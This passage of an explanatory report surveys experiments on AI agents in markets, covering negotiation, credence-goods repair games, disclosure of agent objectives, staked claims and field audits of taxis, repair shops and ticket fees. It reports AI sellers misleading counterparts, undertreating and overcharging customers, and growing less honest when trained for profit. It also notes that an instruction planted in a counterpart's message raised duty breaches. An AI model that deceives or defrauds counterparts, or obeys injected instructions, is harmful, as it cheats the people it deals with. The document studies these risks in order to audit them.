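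The misleading agents usually got the worse price. When only one side knew both limits, the other side, whether buyer or seller, took more than half of the gains from trade. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the uninformed side received about 70 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious offer and the informed one conceded towards it. A buyer that looked only at the price would have thought the seller was generous, but a judge with all the facts rated that seller as misleading.

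*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that compete in a single round of bids. The agents deceived by default. When explicitly permitted to deceive, they included more falsehoods but did not win more often.

However, deception may become profitable if companies train agents to deceive, even unintentionally. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise their financial gains, the agents got better deals and became less honest. This doesn't prove that dishonesty caused the gains. PRESENT found no link between misbehaviour and payouts, but that may not hold in real markets if companies keep whichever agents earn the most.

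Agents recognise some manipulation. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had buyers try unusual tactics on AI agents selling coffee beans. The agents handled familiar tactics well, such as extreme first offers and appeals to authority, and sometimes named them in their reasoning. They were more vulnerable to absurd inventions, such as a fictitious treaty on coffee prices. GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5 per cent of these interactions, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent.

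The researchers fixed the value of a bean at $4 for the seller and $8 for the buyer, so the price alone shows whether either side took a loss. But if a false story pushed the price from $6 to $4.10, the seller would still make a small profit and the deal would not count as a loss. The test therefore detects the most damaging manipulation but misses subtle exploitation like this.

### Prices and transcripts as evidence

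Prices alone aren't enough to distinguish hard bargaining from exploitation in these experiments. The stronger model in Anthropic's market produced a clear price gap, but nothing in the results links that gap to misconduct. In PRESENT, most agents that earned more had done nothing wrong to the counterpart. If 5.5 per cent of agents misbehave and misbehaviour is unrelated to payouts, about five or six of the 100 agents with the highest payouts will have misbehaved, the same as in a random sample of 100. A marketplace that suspended its most expensive sellers would mostly punish agents that had bargained well without misbehaving.

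Transcripts are better evidence when a message contradicts something the reader can check. If the wholesaler's agent says the café chain raised its offer by $10 when the increase was $2, the chain can catch the error from its own log alone. But it can't tell from the log whether $49 is a "fair price", because that depends on costs or on what other buyers pay.

Investigators cannot tell some misleading statements from honest ones without seeing the agent's private instructions. One user in PRESENT described a preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told its counterpart that it was "non-negotiable". Agents overstated preferences in this way in 2.9 per cent of negotiations without a user and 17.4 per cent of those with one. Pan and colleagues counted this separately from misbehaviour because it can be a legitimate tactic. Whether it is exploitative depends on what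 makes an advantage unfair, which is disputed, but nobody can debate a particular case without seeing the instructions.

A false statement alone does not establish exploitation either. Two agents in Anthropic's market arranged a free day out with someone's dog, and their messages included invented personal details, such as a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human. A search for falsehoods would flag that conversation, although no money was at stake.

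An investigator therefore needs prices, messages, and facts from outside the conversation. Suppose the cup wholesaler's agent writes that another buyer will take the cartons at noon, and the chain's agent agrees to $49. Other wholesalers' prices show that the chain paid $3 too much, and the wholesaler's sales records show there was no other buyer. The investigator still has to establish that the lie raised the price, since the chain's agent might have paid $49 anyway.

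Just as an auditor could rerun the wholesaler's agent, the chain can restart its own agent from just before the false message, with and without that message, and compare its next offers. If the offers vary by 10 per cent, about 310 runs of each version would detect a 2 per cent difference with the same error rates as before. The chain would need to have kept the same version of the model and its instructions. The comparison would show only how the lie affected the agent's next offer. To measure the effect on the final price, an investigator would have to rerun the wholesaler's agent too.

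The chain might reasonably leave even if the test found no effect, because a seller whose lie failed this time may succeed next time. To get its money back, the chain will usually have to show that the lie caused it a loss, unless the seller broke a fixed duty that an auditor can check directly.

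## Simulated markets in which AI sellers know more than their customers

Economists have studied what such duties achieve in markets where customers rely on the seller to tell them what they need. When one of the café chain's espresso machines breaks down, the chain doesn't know whether a valve is blocked or the pump has failed. If the repair firm fits a new pump and the machine works again, the chain still doesn't know whether the old pump was broken. Such a repair is a credence good, a service the buyer can't fully judge even after receiving it, because they can't tell whether they needed it or how good it was.

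In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 people play a game that captures this difficulty. They contrast credence goods with wine, whose quality the buyer discovers by drinking it, and clothes, which the buyer can inspect in the shop. Researchers have since had AI agents play the same game.

### What a customer can infer from a repair

Four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth $10 to the customer. An expensive treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs $2 and solves only a small problem. Each seller announces a price for each treatment. A customer then chooses a seller, or stays out of the market and receives $1.60. The chosen seller diagnoses the problem without error, and the customer has to accept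 the treatment and the bill.

A seller can commit three kinds of fraud. Undertreatment means using the cheap treatment on a big problem, and overtreatment means using the expensive one on a small problem. Overcharging means using the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

The customer sees only its payoff, which tells it whether the problem was solved and how much it paid.

| Result | Price paid | What may have happened |
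|---|---|---|
| Not solved | Low | Undertreatment |
| Not solved | High | Undertreatment and overcharging |
| Solved | Low | Honest treatment of a small problem |
| Solved | High | Honest treatment of a big problem, overtreatment or overcharging |

If a customer's problem remains unsolved, the seller must have undertreated it, because only the cheap treatment can fail, and it fails only on big problems. But when the problem is solved, a high bill doesn't prove that the seller cheated, since an honest seller would send the same bill to half its customers.

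Several high bills are more informative than one. An honest seller would charge the same customer the high price five times in a row only 1 time in 32, so a long run of high bills is suspicious. But the customer still can't tell from the bills whether the seller overtreated or overcharged.

### What verifiability and liability should achieve

Without any rules, a seller that cares only about profit uses the cheap treatment on everyone and charges the high price. A customer that expects this has an even chance of getting $10, so its average earnings at a price of p are 5 − p. Staying out earns $1.60, so buying is better only if p is below $3.40. Prices are in whole dollars, so competition should bring the high price down to $3. Each customer then earns $2 on average and each seller earns $1 per customer. The whole market earns $12, compared with $24 under honest treatment.

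Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment it received and pays for that one. This prevents overcharging, but a seller still prefers whichever treatment has the larger markup. If the seller charges $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, it earns $1 either way and has no reason to cheat. A customer who understands this should look for equal markups rather than low prices. In theory, the market then reaches the full $24.

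Liability requires the seller to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. The seller can still charge everyone the high price, but competition should bring that price down to $5, and the market again produces $24. Overcharging under liability moves money from customers to sellers but leaves no problem unsolved. This rule is also the easiest to enforce in the game, because customers can prove undertreatment but can't see the frauds that the rule still allows.

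Dulleck and colleagues report that liability was crucial to efficiency among the human participants, while verifiability had at best a minor effect and reputation had little influence.

### One meeting between AI sellers and AI customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play all the sellers and customers. They gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff. They ran every combination of objective and rule in 50 separate markets.

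In markets without rules, sellers with no objective and those maximising their own payoff always intended to use the cheap treatment and charge the high price. They asked for about $7 or $8, so no customer hired them. Sellers that maximised the total payoff asked for $2 and $6 and attracted almost every customer.

The results under verifiability showed that customers weren't looking at markups. Sellers with no objective charged about $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, earning $2 and $1 respectively. The higher markup on the cheap treatment gave them a reason to undertreat, and they did. Every customer still hired one of these sellers, although the customer could expect to earn only about $1. Sellers maximising their own payoff charged about $5 and $9, with equal markups, and nobody hired them. These sellers also intended to defraud customers, so customers were right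 to stay away, but the prices gave no sign of that intent.

Under liability, every customer entered the market. Sellers without a fairness or total-payoff objective charged about $8 whatever the problem was, which left customers with $2, only slightly more than they would have earned by staying out.

### Sixteen rounds with the same sellers

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents meet for 16 rounds, in 15 markets per condition. They left out liability, which had already solved the problem of participation. In half the markets, sellers kept the same label throughout, so a customer could recognise one that had undertreated it. In the other half, the labels changed at random every round. Customers saw only their own history in both cases.

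Prices fell over the first few rounds and most customers started buying, but the sellers' conduct hardly improved. Those maximising their own payoff undertreated every big problem they took on and overcharged in at least 95 per cent of cases, whether or not customers could recognise them. Sellers with no objective undertreated nearly all big problems when they were anonymous and 87 per cent when they were identifiable.

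Whether identifiable sellers raised or lowered customers' income seemed to depend on the sellers' objective. When sellers maximised their own payoff, customers earned $160 per market if the sellers were anonymous and $55 if they were identifiable. When sellers had no objective, customers earned $103 with anonymous sellers and $184 with identifiable ones. Four customers who stayed out of the market for all 16 rounds would have earned $102 between them.

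The sellers' conduct cannot explain some of these figures. If sellers undertreat every big problem and half of all problems are big, a market can produce at most $12 a round. The markets with anonymous sellers maximising their own payoff produced $15.20. The published averages for prices, participation and income imply that about 69 per cent of the problems treated in those markets were small, compared with 47 per cent where the sellers were identifiable. Customers couldn't have caused this, because they didn't know which problem they had. With more than 600 treatments, chance is also unlikely to explain it, so the simulation may not have assigned problems evenly.

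The last two columns below show customers' income recalculated as if half of the problems in every market had been small, with prices, participation and fraud unchanged.

| Sellers' objective | Anonymous, reported | Identifiable, reported | Anonymous, recalculated | Identifiable, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | $160 | $55 | $79 | $67 |
| None | $103 | $184 | $41 | $71 |

After the recalculation, most of the harm that recognisable sellers appeared to do in the first row disappears. The benefit in the second row shrinks but remains, which fits the small drop in undertreatment. The recalculation is rough, because customers with more unsolved problems might have stayed out of the market more often or forced prices down. But in all four conditions, customers would have earned more by never buying.

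### Seeing fraud and acting on it

The customers had good evidence of undertreatment. When sellers were identifiable and maximised their own payoff, the average customer bought about twelve treatments, and six or seven of them failed. Each failure proved that a particular seller had cheated. Switching would not have helped much, because the other three sellers cheated too, but the customer could leave the market. At the average price of about $4.10, it could expect to earn 90 cents from another treatment by a cheating seller, compared with $1.60 for staying out.

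This differs from the café chain's trouble with its cup wholesaler, where the loss itself was hard to see. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers focused on price levels and entered the market once prices were low enough, whatever the seller's incentives. The customers' choices alone don't show whether they didn't realize they had been cheated or realized it and bought anyway. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by informing some customers that the seller had undertreated them. If those customers kept buying just as often, better detection would not protect them.

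There is some evidence that language models tolerate exploitation they can see. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, *SODE* found that models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate. Models trained to reason at length instead gave too much weight to immediate payoffs. A short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them respond better to their partner's behaviour. These were small open models, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

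People did not do much better as customers in the credence-goods game. The table compares human data from Dulleck and colleagues with results for GPT-5.1, all from markets without verifiability or liability.

| Sellers | Big problems undertreated, anonymous | Big problems undertreated, identifiable | Average price, anonymous | Average price, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | $5.35 | $5.80 |
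| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | $4.66 | $4.63 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | $3.95 | $4.11 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | $4.37 | $5.32 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | $3.43 | $3.42 |

Human sellers cheated less when customers could recognise them, but they also charged more. Their customers earned about $77 per market with anonymous sellers and $60 with identifiable ones, so they too would have done better by staying out. People, like language models, therefore buy from known cheats. The AI sellers, however, behaved more uniformly than the human ones. Undertreatment was moderately common among people, whereas GPT-5.1 undertreated almost always or almost never, depending on one sentence in its instructions.

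The comparison is weakened by a difference in pay. Human sellers received $1.60 when they had no customers and AI sellers received nothing, so the efficiency scores that Erlei and Meub report for the two groups have different zero points. The effect of verifiability is also disputed. Erlei and Meub find that it strongly improved the efficiency of human markets but not of AI ones, while Dulleck and colleagues find only a modest effect. Erlei and Meub compare only the treatments in which sellers competed, whereas Dulleck and colleagues' finding covers their whole experiment.

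The AI customers also had no way to warn one another. A GPT-5.1 seller that attracted any customers usually had about three of the four, compared with one or two for a human seller. If it undertreated all three, at least one would have an unsolved problem in seven rounds out of eight. A public record could expose such a seller quickly. The experiment tested only private memory, so it provides little evidence of how well a shared record would work.

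### Telling customers what the seller's agent is for

Instructions to be fair or to maximise the total payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment. However, sellers told to be fair overtreated about a quarter of small problems, and customers could not detect the waste. Those told to maximise the total payoff set prices so low that together they lost about $60 per market. A profit-seeking firm would have little reason to give its agent either instruction unless doing so attracted customers.

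*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested whether it would. People played the game once, as sellers or customers. Sellers could hand their decisions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and choose its objective. Most did, and the most popular objectives were the seller's own payoff and the total payoff. Customers always saw which sellers had used the model, but only some also saw the objective. The results below are for markets without verifiability or liability.

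| | Objective hidden | Objective shown |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who hired a seller | 66% | 80% |
| Share choosing an agent that maximised the seller's payoff | 53% | 11% |
| Share choosing an agent that maximised the total payoff | 20% | 58% |
| Average income per customer | $1.70 | $2.90 |
| Income as a share of the maximum | 52% | 74% |

When customers couldn't see an agent's objective, they preferred the agents that were going to cheat them. Those agents charged $3 and $5, compared with $4 and $8 for the agents that maximised the total payoff, and the low prices attracted people just as they had attracted GPT-5.1. When customers could see the objective, more of them chose the expensive but honest agent, and sellers also earned slightly more on average.

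Disclosure helped only because customers had better agents to choose from. In another version, every agent maximised its seller's payoff. Showing customers this objective reduced the share who hired anyone from 70 to 56 per cent and barely changed total efficiency. It also reduced sellers' average income from $1.90 to $1.10, so sellers with selfish agents had good reason to hide the objective.

The experimenter guaranteed that each displayed objective was the real one, but customers in a market can't take that for granted. The sellers also didn't know that customers might see their choice, so they had no reason to choose an objective to impress them. Erlei warns that without regulation, every seller would claim to have a caring agent and customers would learn to ignore the claim.

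The company that hosts the underlying model could partly check this by confirming which instructions an agent was running on when it treated a customer. That would catch a seller that advertised one objective and used another, but not one that added further instructions to its stated objective, unless the company disclosed those too.

Even complete instructions do not settle how an agent will act. Both Claude and GPT-5.1 tended to defraud customers when they had no objective, so a seller could truthfully certify that it had never told its agent to put profit first, and the agent could still defraud customers. The same objective also led to different conduct under different rules. When told to care only about fairness, Claude treated customers mostly honestly in an unregulated market but undertreated half of the big problems under verifiability. When told to maximise the total payoff, it was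 honest under verifiability but overcharged 92 per cent of the time under liability, since overcharging doesn't change the total. A customer would therefore learn more from tests of how the agent treats known problems under the rules of that market than from its instructions.

Both studies set the objectives with a sentence in the prompt, and each used only one model, which is now old. A company's agent would probably get its priorities from long instructions and from training on past sales, which can't be condensed into a label that a customer can read. The large effects of disclosure may be partly due to how simple and trustworthy the labels were.

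### Records compared with enforceable promises

Customers who have never dealt with a seller need some other reason to trust it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements that could provide one. Six language models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

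| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single meeting | 0.07 |
| New partners, with records of their own and their past partners' dealings | 0.23 |
| New partners, with records of their own dealings | 0.32 |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

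Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller kind of record can all support complete cooperation among rational players. Reputation therefore scored low because the models failed to use the record. It was accurate and showed every move from the past three rounds, so the models had nothing to detect. They defected in 80 to 100 per cent of meetings with a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Players therefore gained little from a good record, which removed the main reason to build one.

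Adding information about past partners' dealings did not help, although in theory it lets players distinguish a justified defection from cheating. The scores for the two kinds of record are close enough that the difference could be chance. Repetition's lead over reputation is larger, but it is also uncertain because there were only four games. These models punished defectors more readily than the ones in *SODE*, so not all language models are reluctant to retaliate.

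Contracts did best because the game enforced them automatically. Liability has the same advantage in the credence-goods game, where a seller under liability cannot leave a problem unsolved. In a real market, someone has to establish that a seller broke its promise before making it pay.

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested a system in which sellers could stake money on a claim and customers helped to enforce it. Their experiment had 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales, in which sellers could overstate the quality of their products. According to Boston University, buyers on the experimental platform can challenge a claim they believe is misleading and can rate sellers after a purchase. Mehta and colleagues report that staked claims limited deception. They propose staked claims as a remedy because fraudulent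 sellers can manipulate ratings with bots and fake accounts.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested the same idea in simulated markets of AI agents. Enforced stakes again led to better results than reputation alone, even when sellers faced financial pressure to deceive. The sellers' reasoning changed along with their actions, which suggests that they considered the possible penalty when planning.

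A stake, like the threat of lost business in the cup game, has to be larger when cheating is harder to prove. Suppose the cup wholesaler saves $300 on an order by shipping thin cups and claiming their walls are standard thickness. If buyers prove half of such claims false, a stake of $600 removes the profit from lying. If they prove only one in twenty false, the stake has to be $6,000, which is more than the order is worth. An honest wholesaler would lose the same amount whenever someone judged a true claim false.

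A stake works reasonably well for wall thickness, which any buyer can measure once it thinks to, but less well for the espresso machine. If the repair firm stakes money on the claim that the pump had failed, the café chain sees a working machine and has no grounds for a challenge. Only someone who knew the pump's condition before the firm opened the machine can test the claim.

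## Hidden charges in real markets and the audits that found them

An auditor can take an espresso machine with a pump known to be sound, block a valve and send the machine in for repair. This is a test purchase, a transaction staged by someone who already knows the correct price or treatment. Economists have used test purchases to study taxi drivers, garages and computer repair shops, whose customers usually can't check whether a bill is right.

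### Taxi rides in Athens

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Working in threes, the passengers waited out of sight near a taxi rank and left one after another for the same destination, so that they met the same traffic. The first passenger only named the destination, in Greek. The second asked in Greek whether the driver knew the address and explained that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a Greek visitor would probably know the tariff but not the streets, while a foreigner would probably know neither.

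Each passenger carried a hidden GPS logger, so the researchers could calculate the correct fare for every ride and compare it with what the driver asked for. According to an earlier version of the paper, from 2011, the daytime tariff was €1.16 to start and €0.66 a kilometre, with a charge per minute instead of per kilometre when the taxi moved slowly. An average ride of 13 kilometres in free-flowing traffic should have cost about €9.74 by day, or €16.24 at the night rate of €1.16 a kilometre.

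Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), two members of the team, summarise the results in a survey of experiments on credence goods. Drivers overcharged foreigners on 23 per cent of rides and Greek speakers on 6 per cent. An overcharged passenger paid about 25 per cent too much, or €3. Drivers also took longer routes with passengers who said they didn't know the city, whichever language they spoke, but these detours cost them less than €1 on average. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (2013), Balafoutas stresses that most drivers were honest. More than three quarters of the foreigners paid the correct fare, although the driver was unlikely to see them again.

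The evidence is stronger for fares than for routes. Because the tariff fixes the correct fare, a single ride can prove an overcharge. The researchers had no such standard for routes, so they compared each ride with the shortest of the three. Even if every driver were honest, small differences in route would make the other two rides look like detours. But the detours were longer when passengers admitted their ignorance, which points to cheating. That shows how drivers behaved as a group, but it doesn't identify which of them took a long route on purpose.

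Honest mistakes should affect Greeks and foreigners equally, so even if every overcharge of a Greek speaker was a mistake, mistakes would explain only about a quarter of the overcharges of foreigners. Kerschbamer and Sutter acknowledge, however, that drivers may have cheated foreigners because they were outsiders rather than because the foreigners didn't know the tariff.

The team also varied how rich the passengers looked, using a suit and briefcase or casual clothes and a backpack. The 2011 version, with 174 rides, reported that passengers who looked richer suffered more fraud, but the published version, with twice as many rides, found no effect of income.

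### A computer with one broken part

Repairs are harder to audit than taxi rides because a bad repair may come from incompetence. In a 2012 study that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, the economist Schneider made 91 garage visits with a car that had prearranged defects, including a loose battery cable and a missing tail light. Mechanics recommended or made unnecessary repairs on about 30 per cent of visits and missed at least one of the real defects on about 80 per cent. Schneider could not rule out incompetence as the cause of the unnecessary repairs, because mechanics who overlook a missing tail light may also sincerely believe that a sound part needs replacing.

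Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter avoided this difficulty in a 2016 study of computer repair shops in Austria. They bought identical refurbished computers and disabled one of the two memory modules in each, so that the computer wouldn't start and displayed an error message that any competent technician would understand. Their testers took the computers to 61 shops, about a quarter of the country's total. Some testers only asked for a bill, while others also said it was for an insurance company.

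The average bill was €70 without the mention of insurance and €129 with it. The university's IT department then inspected the computers to see what the shops had done. About a third of the increase came from unnecessary parts or services, which only the supposedly insured customers received. The rest, about €40, came from extra working time. Shops billed these customers for about 30 minutes more on average, although replacing a memory module takes only 10 to 15 minutes.

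An insured customer with a €129 bill and a working computer would have no reason to suspect anything. The insurer pays the bill but never sees the computer. A second taxi experiment in Athens found a similar effect over 400 rides. Passengers who said that their employer would reimburse them were about 17 per cent more likely to pay too much than those who only asked for a receipt. An AI buying agent also spends someone else's money, so a seller might expect it to be careless about the price.

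### How a test purchase supports an accusation

An auditor who knows the right answer can establish the loss by calculating how much the customer overpaid. Changing one trait of the customer helps establish the cause. If bills for the same computer with the same fault rise when the customer mentions insurance, neither the difficulty of the repair nor the shop's usual prices can explain the increase. Repeating the test makes chance an unlikely explanation. With the usual statistical error rates, about 50 rides in each role would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between foreigners and Greek speakers.

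Sometimes an auditor must vary two things to understand a seller's motive. Doctors may prescribe expensive drugs to insured patients because they profit from the sale, or because they want the best for patients who won't have to pay. In a 2014 field experiment by Lu, doctors who expected a share of the spending on drugs wrote prescriptions 43 per cent more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected no share treated insured and uninsured patients alike. If concern for patients had caused the difference, it should have appeared among these doctors too.

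These audits measured how common cheating was in a market, but they provide much less evidence about any particular seller, because the Athens team probably never met the same driver twice. A café chain that wants to choose between wholesalers needs to test each one many times, and a seller that receives many similar orders may become suspicious.

A single visit can also mislead an auditor. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a repair firm that deliberately starts with a cheap treatment it knows will fail. The customer comes back because returning is easier than finding another firm, and then pays for the expensive treatment too. An auditor who looked only at the first bill would think the firm was inexpensive. To catch it, the auditor has to check whether the fault is gone, then return and see what happens.

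### Why competition may not expose a hidden fee

Competition may not replace audits, because even honest rivals may not warn customers about hidden charges. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. They assume that some customers are "myopic", meaning that they don't think about extra charges when they choose a product. In a survey they cite, only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

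Their main example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Each myopic guest also spends $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80, so Hilton just breaks even. A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras for free, and tells everyone about Hilton's fees.

The informed guests still book the $80 room at Hilton but avoid the extras, for example by using their own phones and taking taxis instead of parking a car. If the inconvenience is as bad for them as paying $10, the stay costs them the equivalent of $90, less than the $100 at Transparent. Transparent's campaign has helped Hilton's guests and hurt Hilton, but won Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Neither hotel gains by educating guests, so the charges can stay hidden even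 if advertising is free.

The curse requires enough myopic guests to subsidise the informed ones. If only half of Hilton's guests buy the extras, Hilton earns an average of $10 per guest from the extras and has to charge $90 for the room. An informed guest then pays the equivalent of $100 at either hotel. If fewer than half of the guests are myopic, Transparent is the better deal and has a reason to advertise.

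Customers must also be able to avoid the extra charge. Gabaix and Laibson distinguish avoidable add-ons from unavoidable surcharges, and the "pallet handling" fee on the café chain's cups is a surcharge. A café that learned about the fee couldn't avoid it, so it would have no reason to prefer the wholesaler that hid it. An honest competitor therefore has more to gain from exposing an unavoidable fee than an avoidable one, if buyers listen.

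### StubHub moves its fees to the checkout

In January 2014 StubHub, a ticket resale website, began including all fees in the prices that customers saw first. In August 2015 it ran an experiment on several million users, which Blake, Moshary and colleagues analysed in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020). For about ten days, a random half of its visitors in the United States saw prices without fees while they browsed and learned about the fee, about 15 per cent of the ticket price, only at the checkout.

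According to Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces, visitors who saw the fee late were 14 per cent more likely to buy and spent about 21 per cent more overall, which implies that the average purchase cost about 6 per cent more. Blake and colleagues estimate that more expensive tickets accounted for at least 28 per cent of the difference in revenue. This is a minimum because the late fee also attracted people who were less keen on the event and tended to buy cheaper tickets, which lowered the average.

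A fee shown only at checkout leads people to choose a better seat than they otherwise would. Someone who wants to spend $100 selects a ticket listed at $100, then finds that the total is $115. To stay within budget, they would have to go back and find one listed at about $87. Visitors who saw the fee only at checkout went back to look at other tickets more often, and were more likely to do so repeatedly, but some paid the full amount. Even experienced users spent more, though the effect on them was smaller.

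These customers saw the full price before paying, so the charge on their card was not unexpected. Customers made about 114 purchases when StubHub showed fees late for every 100 when it showed them upfront. This means about one in eight late-fee purchases happened only because StubHub showed the fees late, and no buyer could tell whether theirs was one of them. StubHub could measure the effect because it controlled both displays. An outside auditor could have recorded both displays and still not known how customers would respond to each.

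Customers lost less than the extra amount they spent, because they got tickets for their money, often for better seats. Revealing fees late doesn't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that revealed its surcharge for 3D films at the checkout. More people started a purchase, but more also abandoned it, and the two effects cancelled out. However, an experiment that StubHub ran in 2012, which varied the fee display by event instead of by user, gave results very similar to those from 2015.

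After the experiment, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across its whole site. Sellers responded by listing better seats, because buyers had become more willing to choose them. A company that earns more by showing a fee late has little reason to show it early unless a rule forces all its competitors to do the same.

Canada has banned this practice for tickets, according to *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2019 its Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million, plus $500,000 for the investigation. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub over hidden fees in August 2024. Since May 2025, a U.S. Federal Trade Commission rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in advertised prices.

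Such a rule is easy to audit because an inspector only has to compare the first price on the screen with the last one, without showing that anyone was misled. The US rule doesn't cover paper cups, but the café chain could set a similar one for its suppliers by accepting only quotes for the full delivered price and checking each invoice against the quote. It could also have its purchasing agent take every order as far as the checkout before comparing sellers. This would take software little effort, though a person would find it tedious.

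### Many shoppers with the same basket

Often there is no correct price to compare with. A shop may charge what it likes for a jar of peanut butter. In that case, auditors can compare the prices that different customers are charged.

Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, two American non-profits, did this in an investigation of the grocery delivery company Instacart, published in December 2025. They had 437 volunteers fill online baskets with the same groceries from the same stores at the same time. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23 per cent above the lowest. The totals for identical baskets differed by about 7 per cent on average. Instacart replied that it had varied the prices at random and had not used shoppers' personal data. It ended the price tests later that month.

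The investigation showed that people were seeing different prices for the same item. The volunteers shopped at the same time, so changes in the stores' costs could not explain the differences. No shopper could have discovered this alone, since each saw only one price and had no reason to think it unusual.

The audit did not prove that Instacart charged particular people more because of what it knew about them. Random price tests would produce the same spread of prices. To distinguish the two, an auditor would have to match shoppers in everything except one trait, such as their past spending, and repeat the comparison many times. A lasting price gap between shoppers with and without the trait would suggest that prices depended on it, because random prices would average out the same for both groups.

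### Staged deals with AI agents

An auditor who can't rerun the cup wholesaler's AI agent could still send it two buying agents with the same order, budget and deadline, only one of which mentions quotes from other wholesalers. The auditor would repeat this test many times from new accounts, randomly choosing which buyer goes first, to see whether the buyer that mentions no quotes regularly pays more. The auditor could test a single agent hundreds of times, whereas the Athens team could test each driver only once.

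The auditor still needs a way to judge the conversations. One approach is to define duties so precisely that a simple program can tell whether an agent has broken them, without a person or another language model as judge. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) does this for the duties an agent owes its own principal. Its test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, such as a disputed bill or the sale of a used item. The main score covers loyalty, obedience and confidentiality, three duties taken from American agency law.

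Each duty has a mechanical check. An agent breaks the duty of loyalty if it accepts terms below the principal's current limit. It breaks the duty of obedience if it fails to ask before accepting an offer that requires permission. To check confidentiality, Liu gives the agent distinctive private facts, such as an account balance, and searches for them in the messages it sends. The program also flags a message that states the principal's limit together with words such as "the lowest we can accept".

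The counterpart follows a fixed script, so every agent faces the same opponent. If an agent reveals its principal's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and refuses to improve on it. In one negotiation over a broadband bill, an agent asked for a credit of $165 but added that it needed at least $145, and the counterpart gave it $145. Liu also measured the effect of such a remark on a simple rule-based agent that normally secured 70 per cent of the gains available to a faithful negotiator. A single sentence revealing the limit reduced that share to zero.

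Liu tested 17 language models, which met all the conditions for success in 6 to 75 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. These conditions include reaching a deal only when an acceptable one exists. The rule-based agent met them all in 92 per cent of scenarios. The models reached 13,755 agreements and broke at least one duty in 48 per cent of them. In 29 per cent of the agreements with a broken duty, the principal still did better than its limit, so someone looking only at the result would have seen an acceptable deal.

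Liu changes one thing at a time, as the Athens study did. The counterpart plays every situation in seven ways, four of which differ from the cooperative version only in wording. Planting an instruction to the agent in the counterpart's message raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. False deadlines and invented legal limits had no clear effect.

Mechanical checks make an audit repeatable, but someone still has to define what counts as a breach. After inspecting early results, Liu tightened two definitions and removed another kind of disclosure from the main score. The original definitions would have lowered a model's success rate by up to 5.9 points but hardly changed the ranking. The program also misses secrets that an agent paraphrases or reveals through its pattern of offers. The tested models were all open-weight, so anyone can download them, and included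 none of the leading commercial systems. The scripted counterpart exploits a revealed limit more aggressively than current AI negotiators usually do.

For a buyer worried about a seller's agent, the larger gap is that these duties protect the agent's own principal. Liu proposes to have a language model judge false claims to the counterpart, but does not include this in the results. Some duties towards counterparts could have mechanical checks, however. The café chain and its wholesalers might agree on the following:

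| Duty of the wholesaler's agent | How a program could check it |
|---|---|
| Include every mandatory fee in the first quote | Compare the quote with the invoice |
| Describe earlier offers correctly | Compare the claim with the message log |
| State the wall thickness of the cups before the sale | Look for the figure in the messages and compare it with a measurement |
| Mention another buyer only if there is one | Compare the claim with the wholesaler's records |

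The first two checks need only the chain's own data. The third requires someone to measure a cup, and the last requires access to the wholesaler's files.

### Whether tests predict real conduct

The main objection to testing AI agents is that an agent that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this can happen even if the agent is competent, pursues a known goal and does not try to deceive.

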